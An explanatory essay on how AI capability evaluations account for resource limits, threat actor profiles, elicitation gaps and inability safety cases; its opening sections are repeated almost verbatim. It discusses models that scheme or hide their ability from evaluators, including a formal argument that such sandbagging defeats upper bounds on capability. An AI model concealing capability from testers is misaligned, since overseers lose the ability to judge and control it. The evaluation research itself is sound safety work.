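# How AI capability evaluations account for workarounds to assumed resource constraints

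## What a capability claim assumes about resources

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, alone or with a user, under stated conditions. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms run others. The results affect whether a model goes on sale, who may use it and how heavily the company guards it. A finding that a model can do something dangerous is fairly easy to interpret, because somebody saw it happen, but a finding that it cannot is harder. Nobody can test a model under every condition, and a negative finding nearly always assumes unstated limits on compute, money, time, skill, materials or access.

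Take an invented claim: this model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. Suppose that evaluators set the model forty practice break-ins and it failed at all of them. The claim then depends on at least these limits:

- The model had a fixed amount of test-time compute, which is the computation a model spends while working on a task, as opposed to during training. Evaluators often cap it with a token budget, the maximum amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt.
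- It worked inside one particular scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.
- Nobody had taught it hacking by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.
- The amateur stays an amateur, and does not hire a specialist, buy ready-made attack software or spend a year learning.
- Nobody inside the hospital hands over a password.
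- No better model comes within the amateur's reach while people still rely on the claim.

A capability claim may depend on limits on compute, money, time, skill, materials or access. Each such limit, stated or unstated, is a resource assumption.

Real claims have the same structure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. One reason it gives is that the model's remaining failures "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". That reason matters most for a group that has no experts. A state programme that already employs experts does not need a substitute, and the quoted reason does not cover how much work the model would save it.

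### Which limits matter

Resource, logistics and access limits differ in how people can get around them. Resource limits in the narrow sense are limits on compute, money and time, and money can usually buy some of the other two. Logistics limits concern obtaining particular materials and equipment and delivering them to where they have to work. Money helps less reliably with these, since a supplier may refuse the order or a shipment may spoil. Access limits arise when someone else controls a thing that already exists. For example, a laboratory has a locked door, and the developer of a closed model keeps its trained parameters (the weights) on its own servers, sells use of the model through accounts and can cancel those accounts. A thief or a helpful insider can remove an access limit quickly. The developer of an open-weight model has already removed it by letting anyone download, run and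 modify the weights.

Skill is partly a matter of money, because an actor can hire skilled people. But some skill is tacit knowledge, which is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing, and an actor who lacks it may need months beside someone who has it. Evaluators also use time to describe what a model can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model that cannot finish a month-long task in one go may still be useful to someone who can split the task into day-long pieces.

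In any given case, most of these limits make no difference. A binding constraint is one that prevents the outcome, so relaxing it would change the result. Which constraint binds depends on who is acting. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers software developers employed at critical infrastructure who turn against it. They can already program and know the site, so a model that excels at programming or at scouting the target from outside gives them little. They lack the ability to move from one machine to the next inside the network, so the evaluation should test the model for that ability. An outsider would lack different things. This is why evaluators write a threat actor profile, which describes the skill, money, time, organisation and equipment of the person or group whose misuse they are assessing.

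### The inability argument

Companies use "cannot" claims to support inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. The claim is strong because it has to hold with the safeguards switched off. A developer who relies on refusals, filters or monitoring makes a different argument, usually called a control argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers at that time relied primarily on inability to argue that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

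*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the standard version into premises. Resource assumptions enter at every one of them.

1. A red team, meaning people assigned to act as an adversary in order to test a system or a judgement, has identified the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm with all restrictions removed. Which strategies look feasible depends on what the red team thinks the adversary can buy, make or steal.
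2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, testable stand-ins for the harmful act, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. This requires every feasible strategy to pass through the skill that the proxy measures.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. The evaluators' own purse matters here: how much data, compute and engineering time they spent.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. An adversary with better training examples than the evaluators would defeat this premise.
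5. The system stays incapable while it learns, or while people modify it, during the period of deployment. That is an assumption about what time will add.
6. The red team matches users and AI systems at thinking up harmful strategies, which is partly a question of how many people it has and for how long.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this for cyberattacks. It starts from a risk model made up of an actor, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. "Cannot" then means that the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. That is a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person performs with a model than with other available resources, so the evaluators need to know how non-experts and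 apprentices score with only internet search. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text.

The template also makes the standard of elicitation depend on the actor. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, software, extra compute or further training. Modest effort may be enough for a risk model about amateurs. For a sophisticated actor, Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to keep refining prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until returns diminish. They acknowledge that this may still fall short, since a nation state may have a private collection of software flaws to train on, so they propose setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for some unseen improvement. They also acknowledge that the template measures how skilled an attacker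 becomes but not how many more attacks the same attacker can run, which is a real gap if a model mostly saves labour.

### What a test can bound

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what evaluators of an existing model must assume: that they have considered every relevant threat, that their proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. A proxy task is valid only if a model must be able to do it to succeed at the dangerous task, so one unanticipated path to the harm makes the proxy invalid. I think this problem is hard to get around. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, submit them to outside experts, and stop development where the justification fails.

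## What a capability claim assumes about resources

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, alone or with a user, under stated conditions. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside firms also run their own. The results influence whether a company releases a model, who may use it and how strictly the company safeguards it. A finding that a model can do something dangerous is fairly easy to interpret, because evaluators saw it happen. A finding that it cannot is harder to interpret, because nobody can test a model under every condition, and the finding nearly always depends on unstated limits on compute, money, time, skill, materials or access.

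Take an invented claim: this model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. Suppose that evaluators set the model forty practice break-ins and it failed at all of them. The claim then depends on at least these limits:

- The model had a fixed amount of test-time compute, which is the computation a model spends while working on a task, as opposed to during training. Evaluators often cap it with a token budget, the maximum amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt.
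- It worked inside one particular scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.
- Nobody had taught it hacking by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.
- The amateur stays an amateur, and does not hire a specialist, buy ready-made attack software or spend a year learning.
- Nobody inside the hospital hands over a password.
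- No better model comes within the amateur's reach while people still rely on the claim.

A resource assumption is a stated or unstated limit on compute, money, time, skill, materials or access that a capability claim depends on.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. One reason it gives is that the model's remaining failures "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". This reason applies most strongly to a group that has no experts. A state programme that already employs experts does not need a substitute, and the quoted reason does not cover how much work the model would save it.

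### Which limits matter

Resource, logistics and access limits can be overcome in different ways. Resource limits in the narrow sense are quantities of compute, money and time, and money can usually buy some of the other two. Logistics limits concern particular physical things: materials, equipment, and their delivery to the place where they have to work. Money helps less reliably with these, since a supplier may refuse the order or a shipment may spoil. Access limits arise when someone else controls a thing that already exists. For example, a laboratory may be locked, or the developer of a closed model may keep its trained parameters (the weights) on its own servers, sell use of the model through accounts and cancel those accounts at will. A thief or a helpful insider can remove an access limit in an afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model has already removed it by letting anyone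 download, run and modify the weights.

Actors with money can hire some of the skill they lack. But some skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing, and an actor who lacks it may need months working beside someone who has it. Evaluators also use time to describe a model's capability. They report its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model that cannot finish a month-long task in one go may still be useful to someone who can split the work into day-long tasks.

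In any given case, most of these limits make no difference to the outcome. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would change the result, and which one binds depends on who is acting. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes software developers at critical infrastructure who turn against their employer. They can already program and already know the site, so a model that excels at programming or at scouting the target from outside gives them little help. The evaluation therefore focuses on moving from one machine to the next inside the network. An outsider would face a different constraint. For this reason, evaluators write a threat actor profile, which describes the skill, money, time, organisation and equipment of the person or group whose misuse they are assessing.

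### The inability argument

Companies use "cannot" claims to argue that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. This is called an inability argument. It requires a strong claim, because the claim has to hold with the safeguards switched off. A developer who relies on filters or monitoring is making a control argument instead. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at that time relied primarily on inability to argue that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

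*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the standard version into premises. Resource assumptions enter at every one of them.

1. A red team, meaning people who act as an adversary in order to test a system or a judgement, has identified the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm with all restrictions removed. Which strategies look feasible depends on what the red team thinks the adversary can buy, make or steal.
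2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, testable stand-ins for the harmful act, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. This requires every feasible strategy to pass through the skill that the proxy measures.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. The evaluators' own purse matters here: how much data, compute and engineering time they spent.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. An adversary with better training examples than the evaluators would defeat this premise.
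5. The system stays incapable while it learns, or while people modify it, during the period of deployment. That is an assumption about what time will add.
6. The red team is competitive with users and AI systems at thinking up harmful strategies, which is partly a question of how many people it has and for how long.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means to claim that a model "cannot" enable a cyberattack. It starts from a risk model that combines an actor, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. In this example, the claim means that the model does not raise the non-expert to the next tier of skill, that of a cybersecurity apprentice. This is a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than with other available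 resources, so the evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to get into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text.

The template also ties the standard of elicitation to the actor. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, software, extra compute or further training. Modest effort may be enough for amateurs. For sophisticated actors, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep refining prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until returns diminish. They admit that this may still fall short, since a nation state may have a private collection of software flaws to train on, so they propose setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for some unseen improvement. They also concede that the template measures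 how skilled an attacker becomes but not how many attacks the same attacker can now run, which is a real gap if a model mostly saves labour.

### What a test can bound

In *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that evaluators of an existing model must assume that they have considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. A proxy task is valid only if a model must be able to do it to succeed at the dangerous task, so a single unanticipated path to the harm makes the proxy invalid. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, submit them to outside experts, and stop development where the justification fails.

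Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows on a benchmark. These are flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. When a project called Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The difference between the performance a test measured and what the model could reach with better elicitation is called an elicitation gap.

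A simple notation separates the test from the claim. It serves exposition only and is not standard in the field. Let P(m, r) be the success probability of model m with resources r, where r stands for the whole bundle of compute, money, weeks, skills, materials and access. A test measures P at one bundle, r₀. The claim concerns every bundle that the actor could obtain, a set R:

P(m, r) ≤ t for every r in R,

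where t is the largest probability that the decision-maker will tolerate. Even the one measured point is blurry. Forty failures in forty independent attempts, as in the hospital example, are compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Getting from r₀ to R takes more. The inference is sound if r₀ is at least as generous as every bundle in R, if extra resources never hurt, and if the evaluators used r₀ at least as well as the actor would.

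Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle meet such a standard for misuse by people. Evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, perhaps by using resources attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. If the weights leaked, evaluators would lose most of this advantage.

An inability claim is harder to establish for a system that acts on its own, because R then includes whatever the system could get for itself. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, call the resources and opportunities open to a system its affordances. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do with its present affordances, reachable capabilities add what it could do with affordances it can acquire from there, and absolute capabilities cover any hypothetical set of affordances. In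 their example, GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it can find a calculator. A test without the browser therefore measures the contextual capability and misses the reachable one. The broadest inability claims cover absolute capabilities, and no finite set of failed tests comes close to establishing them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used".

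### What has changed since 2024

Developers now state more of their assumptions. Google DeepMind published a full inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the effect that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found it unusually open about its structure and its possible points of failure. It still left R vague. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with scaffold, long-term memory and tools, nor which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. They judged that the tests moderately confirm poor performance on the tasks DeepMind designed and only weakly confirm inability in deployment. (They applied the standard for a deployment decision, and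 it was unclear to them whether DeepMind had used the document for one.)

Frameworks that companies write for their own testing have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one of them 75% for matching elicitation to threat actors. The company promises to scale its effort to those actors' resources, but gives too little detail about what it assumes those resources are.

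Upper bounds on capability have, if anything, become harder to establish. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, offers a formal argument about which inputs a model and its evaluator can each tell apart. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws can work out which inputs look alike to the evaluator and answer as a weaker model would, without its answers revealing this. A model that confuses two inputs the evaluator can separate has to answer both the same way, which the evaluator can detect. Tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a model can discriminate, but not an upper bound unless the model cooperates. The result is idealised because it concerns only telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence, and assumes the model can compute the weaker model's answers. It applies to models that hide ability, and much less to the ordinary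 case in which evaluators did not try hard enough.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends a few long, expensive runs in real settings, with a person removing obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as CAPTCHAs. It argues that a few runs can show how far a system can get, although estimating an average would require a large sample. The result is still a lower bound on the system's capability, though a higher one.

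Elsewhere, companies have stopped arguing that their models lack the capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra and Sol both meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's case in those fields now has to rest on safeguards, which depend on limiting access, so it assumes that accounts stay under control and nobody steals the weights. Companies still claim inability in narrower cases. OpenAI says that Sol, unlike Astra, falls short of High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that models probably lack strong covert capabilities as one premise among several, and lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

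### Workarounds, and two ways to be wrong

A workaround is any way of reaching the outcome despite an assumed limit. There are five kinds:

- getting more of the resource, as when an attacker pays for a thousand attempts where the test allowed ten;
- substituting another resource, as when money hires the missing skill or a calculator replaces arithmetic;
- taking another route, for instance tricking an employee out of a password when the software has no usable flaw;
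- borrowing, with or without permission: a colleague's laboratory, a stolen account, stolen weights;
- waiting until prices fall or a stronger open-weight model appears.

In the notation, extra resources, substitution and borrowing move the actor to a different r. A new route changes P, because the original estimate omitted that route. Waiting enlarges R or replaces m.

Evaluators can err by assuming a limit that an actor can avoid, or a workaround that fails in practice. Gekker and colleagues write that a missed capability leads to a dangerous release, while an overly strict evaluation restricts useful models and uses up trust that people will want when a real danger appears. A single test setting can cause either error. If a model has internet access while being tested on whether it can discover new software flaws, it may look up a known flaw, which evaluators could mistake for a discovery.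 Turning off the internet prevents this but imposes a restriction that hardly any real attacker faces.

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as evidence that this limit is avoidable. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment caused 45 minutes of runaway orders. Neither accident required stealth, only access to a privileged channel and a lapse in ordinary controls. The accidents show that another route to severe harm exists, but not that a given model would have that access.

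Gekker and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a model that writes malicious code which most basic security products would catch. A test that scores the code by whether it runs would record a success, even though the code would probably do no damage on a monitored network.

### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group wants to use a model to steal from a company. The group must get an employee's password by email, enter the payment system, send a transfer that nobody stops, and turn the money into cash. The numbers here are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

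| Step | Chance of success | Total if this step became certain |
|---|---|---|
| Get the password | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| Enter the payment system | 0.8 | 0.9% |
| Send the transfer | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| Turn it into cash | 0.02 | 36% |

The group needs all four steps to succeed, so the probabilities multiply: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0072, or about 0.7%. A model that writes perfect deceptive emails raises the total only to 0.8%, because cashing out is the binding constraint. An evaluator who tested only the emails would see a striking result even though the danger had barely changed.

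Suppose the group finds a second, independent way to cash out, with a success probability of 0.3. Cashing out now fails only if both ways fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.7) = 0.314, and the total rises to 0.36 × 0.314, or about 11%. That is roughly sixteen times the original figure, and no test of the original route would have detected the increase. Improvements to the other steps also begin to matter, since perfect emails would now add more than a percentage point to the total.

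That sum depends mostly on the assumption that the two ways succeed or fail independently. If q is the chance that the second way succeeds given that the existing one has failed, the total is 0.36 × (0.02 + 0.98q), which gives 11% at q = 0.3 and 2.5% at q = 0.05. If the existing way fails because the victim's bank freezes the money within the hour, the freeze blocks the second way too. Then q is zero and the total is back at 0.7%, however good the second way looked when tested with unfrozen money.

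## Describing who might misuse a model and what they can obtain

The probabilities in the theft example applied to one imagined group, and would be different for a group with a friend inside the bank or a year to spend on the theft. An evaluator has to use a group's profile to decide how many attempts the model gets in testing, which tools it may use, and who works with it and for how long.

### Six attributes

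*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an adversary by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it fixes in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an existing product | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do | Whether testers stop at prompts or also build scaffolds and fine-tune |
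| Domain knowledge | Nothing relevant | Intuitive, inventive mastery | Which steps testers supply as hints, and whom they recruit |
| Organisation | One to four people doing everything | An institution of 100 or more | Number of people, division of labour, number of sessions |
| Infrastructure | What the public can get | Large permanent facilities | Software, equipment and network |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Token budget, number of attempts, purchased tools |
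| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Length of the test, including practice |

A complete profile has one tier in each row, or a range where the evaluator is unsure. The rows are separate because real adversaries are stronger in some areas than in others. Zhang's first example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has several months but less than $1,000, and has little experience with AI. Calling this person "moderately capable" would be fair but would not help a tester. The researcher already knows microbiology, so a quiz on the subject would measure help they do not need. Zhang suggests planning tasks instead, with doctoral or postdoctoral researchers as participants.

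Domain knowledge also affects how much of the task the tester should give the model at the start. Suppose the actor could do the first three steps of an attack unaided and needs help with the fourth. If the model has to start from nothing and fails at the first step, it fails the test without attempting the fourth. Zhang proposes giving the model the first three steps as hints. Similarly, he argues that a short test understates what attackers could do, because participants spend the first part of a session learning an unfamiliar test environment, which real attackers would not have to do with their own equipment.

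The money tiers are based on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses figures from the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders stay inside a network before being noticed. The median was 14 days in 2025. These figures exclude the time before the intruder gets in. Zhang acknowledges this and treats them as a rough proxy, but an evaluator who treated 14 days as the attacker's total time would make the test too short.

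The tiers are also harder to apply than they look. Zhang puts the graduate researcher in the second technical tier, for people who run and control their own models, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer products, who belongs in the first. He puts a criminal group in the infrastructure tier for actors who own their equipment, but describes the group as using rented servers. The choice of tier matters because someone who can run an open-weight model at home escapes the monitoring a company applies to its own service. Zhang checked his scheme against published criteria for a good taxonomy, but a better check would be to have several evaluators classify the same actors independently and see whether they agree.

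### What developers' policies describe

Zhang also read the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. He copied every description of an actor who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, gives the most concrete attacker profile. Its attacker has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, spends three months and $1 million on compute, and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator can compare a test with this profile and see, for example, that test runs costing $5,000 covered half a percent of the attacker's budget. The profile leaves some details open, such as whether the attacker has accomplices. Because the $1 million is for compute, it may not cover hiring a specialist or buying a software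 flaw.

Most of the other descriptions use only general labels. Microsoft refers to "a well-resourced and expert actor" and Meta to "a group with extensive resources". Amazon is a little more specific about cyberattacks, describing a moderately skilled actor as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of the subject. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but for cyberattacks it refers to "professional hackers" without giving them a budget. Anthropic describes several kinds of actor for weapons and none for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor in either field. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published anything of the kind, even though they cannot withdraw a model after release.

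Several of the same companies promise realistic tests. Microsoft wants evaluators to extrapolate from the resources spent on elicitation to those available to actors, and OpenAI wants to approximate the high end of what threat actors could achieve. Outsiders can't check these promises without knowing which actors each company has in mind.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades companies on whether they justify their elicitation as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors, with details such as how much compute they use for fine-tuning. OpenAI gets 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind 50%, and Amazon 25%. The other five, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, NAVER and Cohere, get zero. Magic describes the most concrete attacker but gets no credit for matching its tests to one, while OpenAI gets the highest grade but describes its attackers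 rather loosely. A developer needs both a concrete description of the attacker and tests that match it. The grades are for written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions assessed.

A profile can also go out of date. Ten of the twelve companies score 10% or less for tracking changes outside their own models, such as threat actors gaining new abilities or elicitation becoming cheaper. Meta scores 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

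Zhang used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and release, which include training models without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Those two measures contain the model and don't affect which outsiders might misuse it.

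According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in secure systems independently, or by attacking well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. If the model supplies the skill, its user's skill matters much less. Someone still has to get access to the model and pay for the runs, so the money and time rows of a profile still matter.

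### What the actor has without the model

The best-known scale of attackers comes from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights from theft. RAND is an American research organisation, and Google DeepMind refers to its scale when setting security levels. As Zhang summarises it, the scale has five tiers:

1. amateur attempts;
2. professional opportunistic efforts, for example one person proficient in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment;
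3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions;
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

Each tier combines headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. This works reasonably well for theft by hacking, where the five tend to rise together, but badly for a microbiologist with years of training and almost no money. The scale also describes who could steal a model, and those people may not be the ones who would gain most from using it.

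In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno, an intern there, compares an actor's position to a ladder in front of a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents the difficulty of causing the harm, not its severity. The ladder's rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials, access and staff. A state or a criminal organisation already has many rungs, a novice has few, and the model adds some. For example, the model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges.

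Musheno wants evaluators to report the harm and its threshold, the actor's existing ladder, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also report which human and physical obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders. The bottleneck deserves the most attention because an added rung may not bring the actor closer to causing harm, although the image of a ladder suggests that it does. In the theft example, perfect deceptive emails barely helped because the thieves could not cash out.

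Subtracting what an actor can already do gives the marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the risk from means already within reach. In the notation of the previous section, it is

P(m, r) − P(m₀, r),

where m₀ is the best substitute the actor could use if the developer withheld model m. The answer depends heavily on the choice of m₀. Suppose that novices succeed at some task 2% of the time with a search engine, 10% with an existing open-weight model and 12% with the new model. The new model adds ten percentage points by the first comparison and two by the second.

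Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI researchers tested it on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. On that test, the release added little to what people could already download. Zhang reports that the researchers still concluded that the release could add new capabilities for biological harm.

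Comparing each model only with the latest rival can hide a cumulative increase. If five companies in turn each release a model that adds two points to the one before, every release looks minor, but the total rises by ten. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises a related concern that safeguard standards could slip across the whole industry, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge the adequacy of their safeguards relative to competitors.

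Two developers may also use the same m₀ and still get incomparable results because they assume different actors. The substitute has to be one that the actor could use. A company could use an open-weight model that needs a rack of expensive processors, but a student perhaps could not, unless somebody rents it out by the hour.

### One profile as a test

Zhang's second example is a criminal group much like the thieves. It has five members under informal leadership. They can build software around a model, know the basics of hacking, rent their servers, have between $50,000 and $1 million, and want their money within a week. For such a group he suggests several continuous sessions and a test of whether the model speeds up research on the target. A fuller protocol could look like this, with invented details:

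1. **People.** Five programmers who understand security concepts but have never broken into a company work together for five days. They get an extra day beforehand to learn the environment.
2. **Model.** They use the new model through ordinary accounts. They may build scaffolds but not fine-tune anything, since nobody in the group knows how.
3. **Tools and target.** They have commercial attack software and a copy of a mid-sized company's network, with ordinary monitoring and with staff who answer email.
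4. **Hints.** The evaluators explain the general method of such attacks and nothing about this target.
5. **Comparison.** Other teams get the same conditions and everything except the new model, including search engines and older models. One team on each side would prove little, so there have to be several.
6. **Score.** The evaluators record how far each team gets and how fast. They estimate the chance of cashing out separately, because no practice network includes it.

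The evaluators also run the model on the break-in by itself, and for this they need to set the number of attempts. Suppose the group would spend $20,000 on using the model, each attempt costs $40 and takes two hours, and an account allows ten attempts at once. The money buys 500 attempts. Five days allow 60 attempts in a row, or 600 with ten running at once.

| Spending on the model | Time | Attempts the money allows | Attempts the time allows | Attempts to test |
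|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5 days | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| $200,000 | 5 days | 5,000 | 600 | 600 |
| $20,000 | 90 days | 500 | 10,800 | 500 |
| $200,000 | 90 days | 5,000 | 10,800 | 5,000 |

Ten times the money alone adds only a fifth more attempts, because time becomes the binding constraint. Eighteen times the time alone adds none. The two together multiply the attempts by ten. An evaluator who varied one limit at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. (How much the extra attempts would raise the success rate is a separate matter, and depends on the task.)

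With the larger bundle, the group could make more attempts and also learn a good deal about its target in three months. It could also pay someone to fine-tune an open-weight model, since Zhang's estimates put a dedicated set of processors for fine-tuning within the $50,000 to $1 million tier. That would move the group up a tier in technical sophistication, and the ban on fine-tuning in step 2 would no longer be justified.

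Zhang wants developers to publish such profiles in their policies before they test, and then to explain in the document that accompanies each model how the tests handled all six attributes. An outside body would check that the document matches the policy. This follows a practice in medicine and economics, where researchers register their analysis plans in advance so that they cannot pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. A developer that can choose the attacker profile after seeing the results is similarly tempted to pick the one that makes its model look safest.

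### Hiring, pooling and borrowing

A profile of this kind records what the actor has on the first day, but the actor's situation can change. In the second row of the table, the group with $200,000 and five days is short of time, which it can fix by opening nine more accounts. It can then run a hundred attempts at once, which gives it time for 6,000 in five days, so it can use its full 5,000. The extra accounts help the group as much as 85 extra days would, even though none of the six attributes has changed.

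Google DeepMind's framework has a similar weakness. The company reasons that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to threaten its model weights at the level of RAND's third tier. This is plausible, but such an actor could get the weights without stealing them if a more capable group stole them and put them online.

Zhang's scheme offers a partial reply. He defines infrastructure as what the actor controls now and financial capacity as what the actor can acquire, including staff, laboratory access and software flaws. An evaluator can therefore start from the profile, work out how far the actor's money and time could raise the other four rows, and test at the resulting level. Sharkey and colleagues reason the same way about the reachable capabilities of AI systems. This approach means giving up Zhang's claim that the tiers do not constrain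 one another, because an actor with enough money and six months will seldom stay at the bottom of the other rows.

The danger then is assuming that every actor can get everything money can buy. Hiring a specialist, for example, fails if no suitable one exists, or if the specialist refuses the job, is less skilled than promised or goes to the police. The forty European plots are some evidence that attackers often make do with little, although the figures cover what the plotters spent, not what they could have raised. A sensible compromise is to list each purchase a test assumes, with its price, delay and rough chance of working. Readers who think a purchase is unrealistic can then remove it and see what remains.

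### Actors who need little help

Testing the most capable actor evaluators can imagine is the cautious choice for a claim that a model cannot bring about some harm, but it can be the wrong choice for a claim that the model adds little. If the model raises experts' success rate from 60% to 62% and novices' from zero to 15%, a test on experts will find a gain of two percentage points and miss the larger gain among novices.

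One view is that a model seldom helps the strongest actors most, so evaluators should look for actors who have nearly everything they need except what the model supplies. Gekker and colleagues describe one such group, disgruntled software developers who know the site but cannot move between machines.

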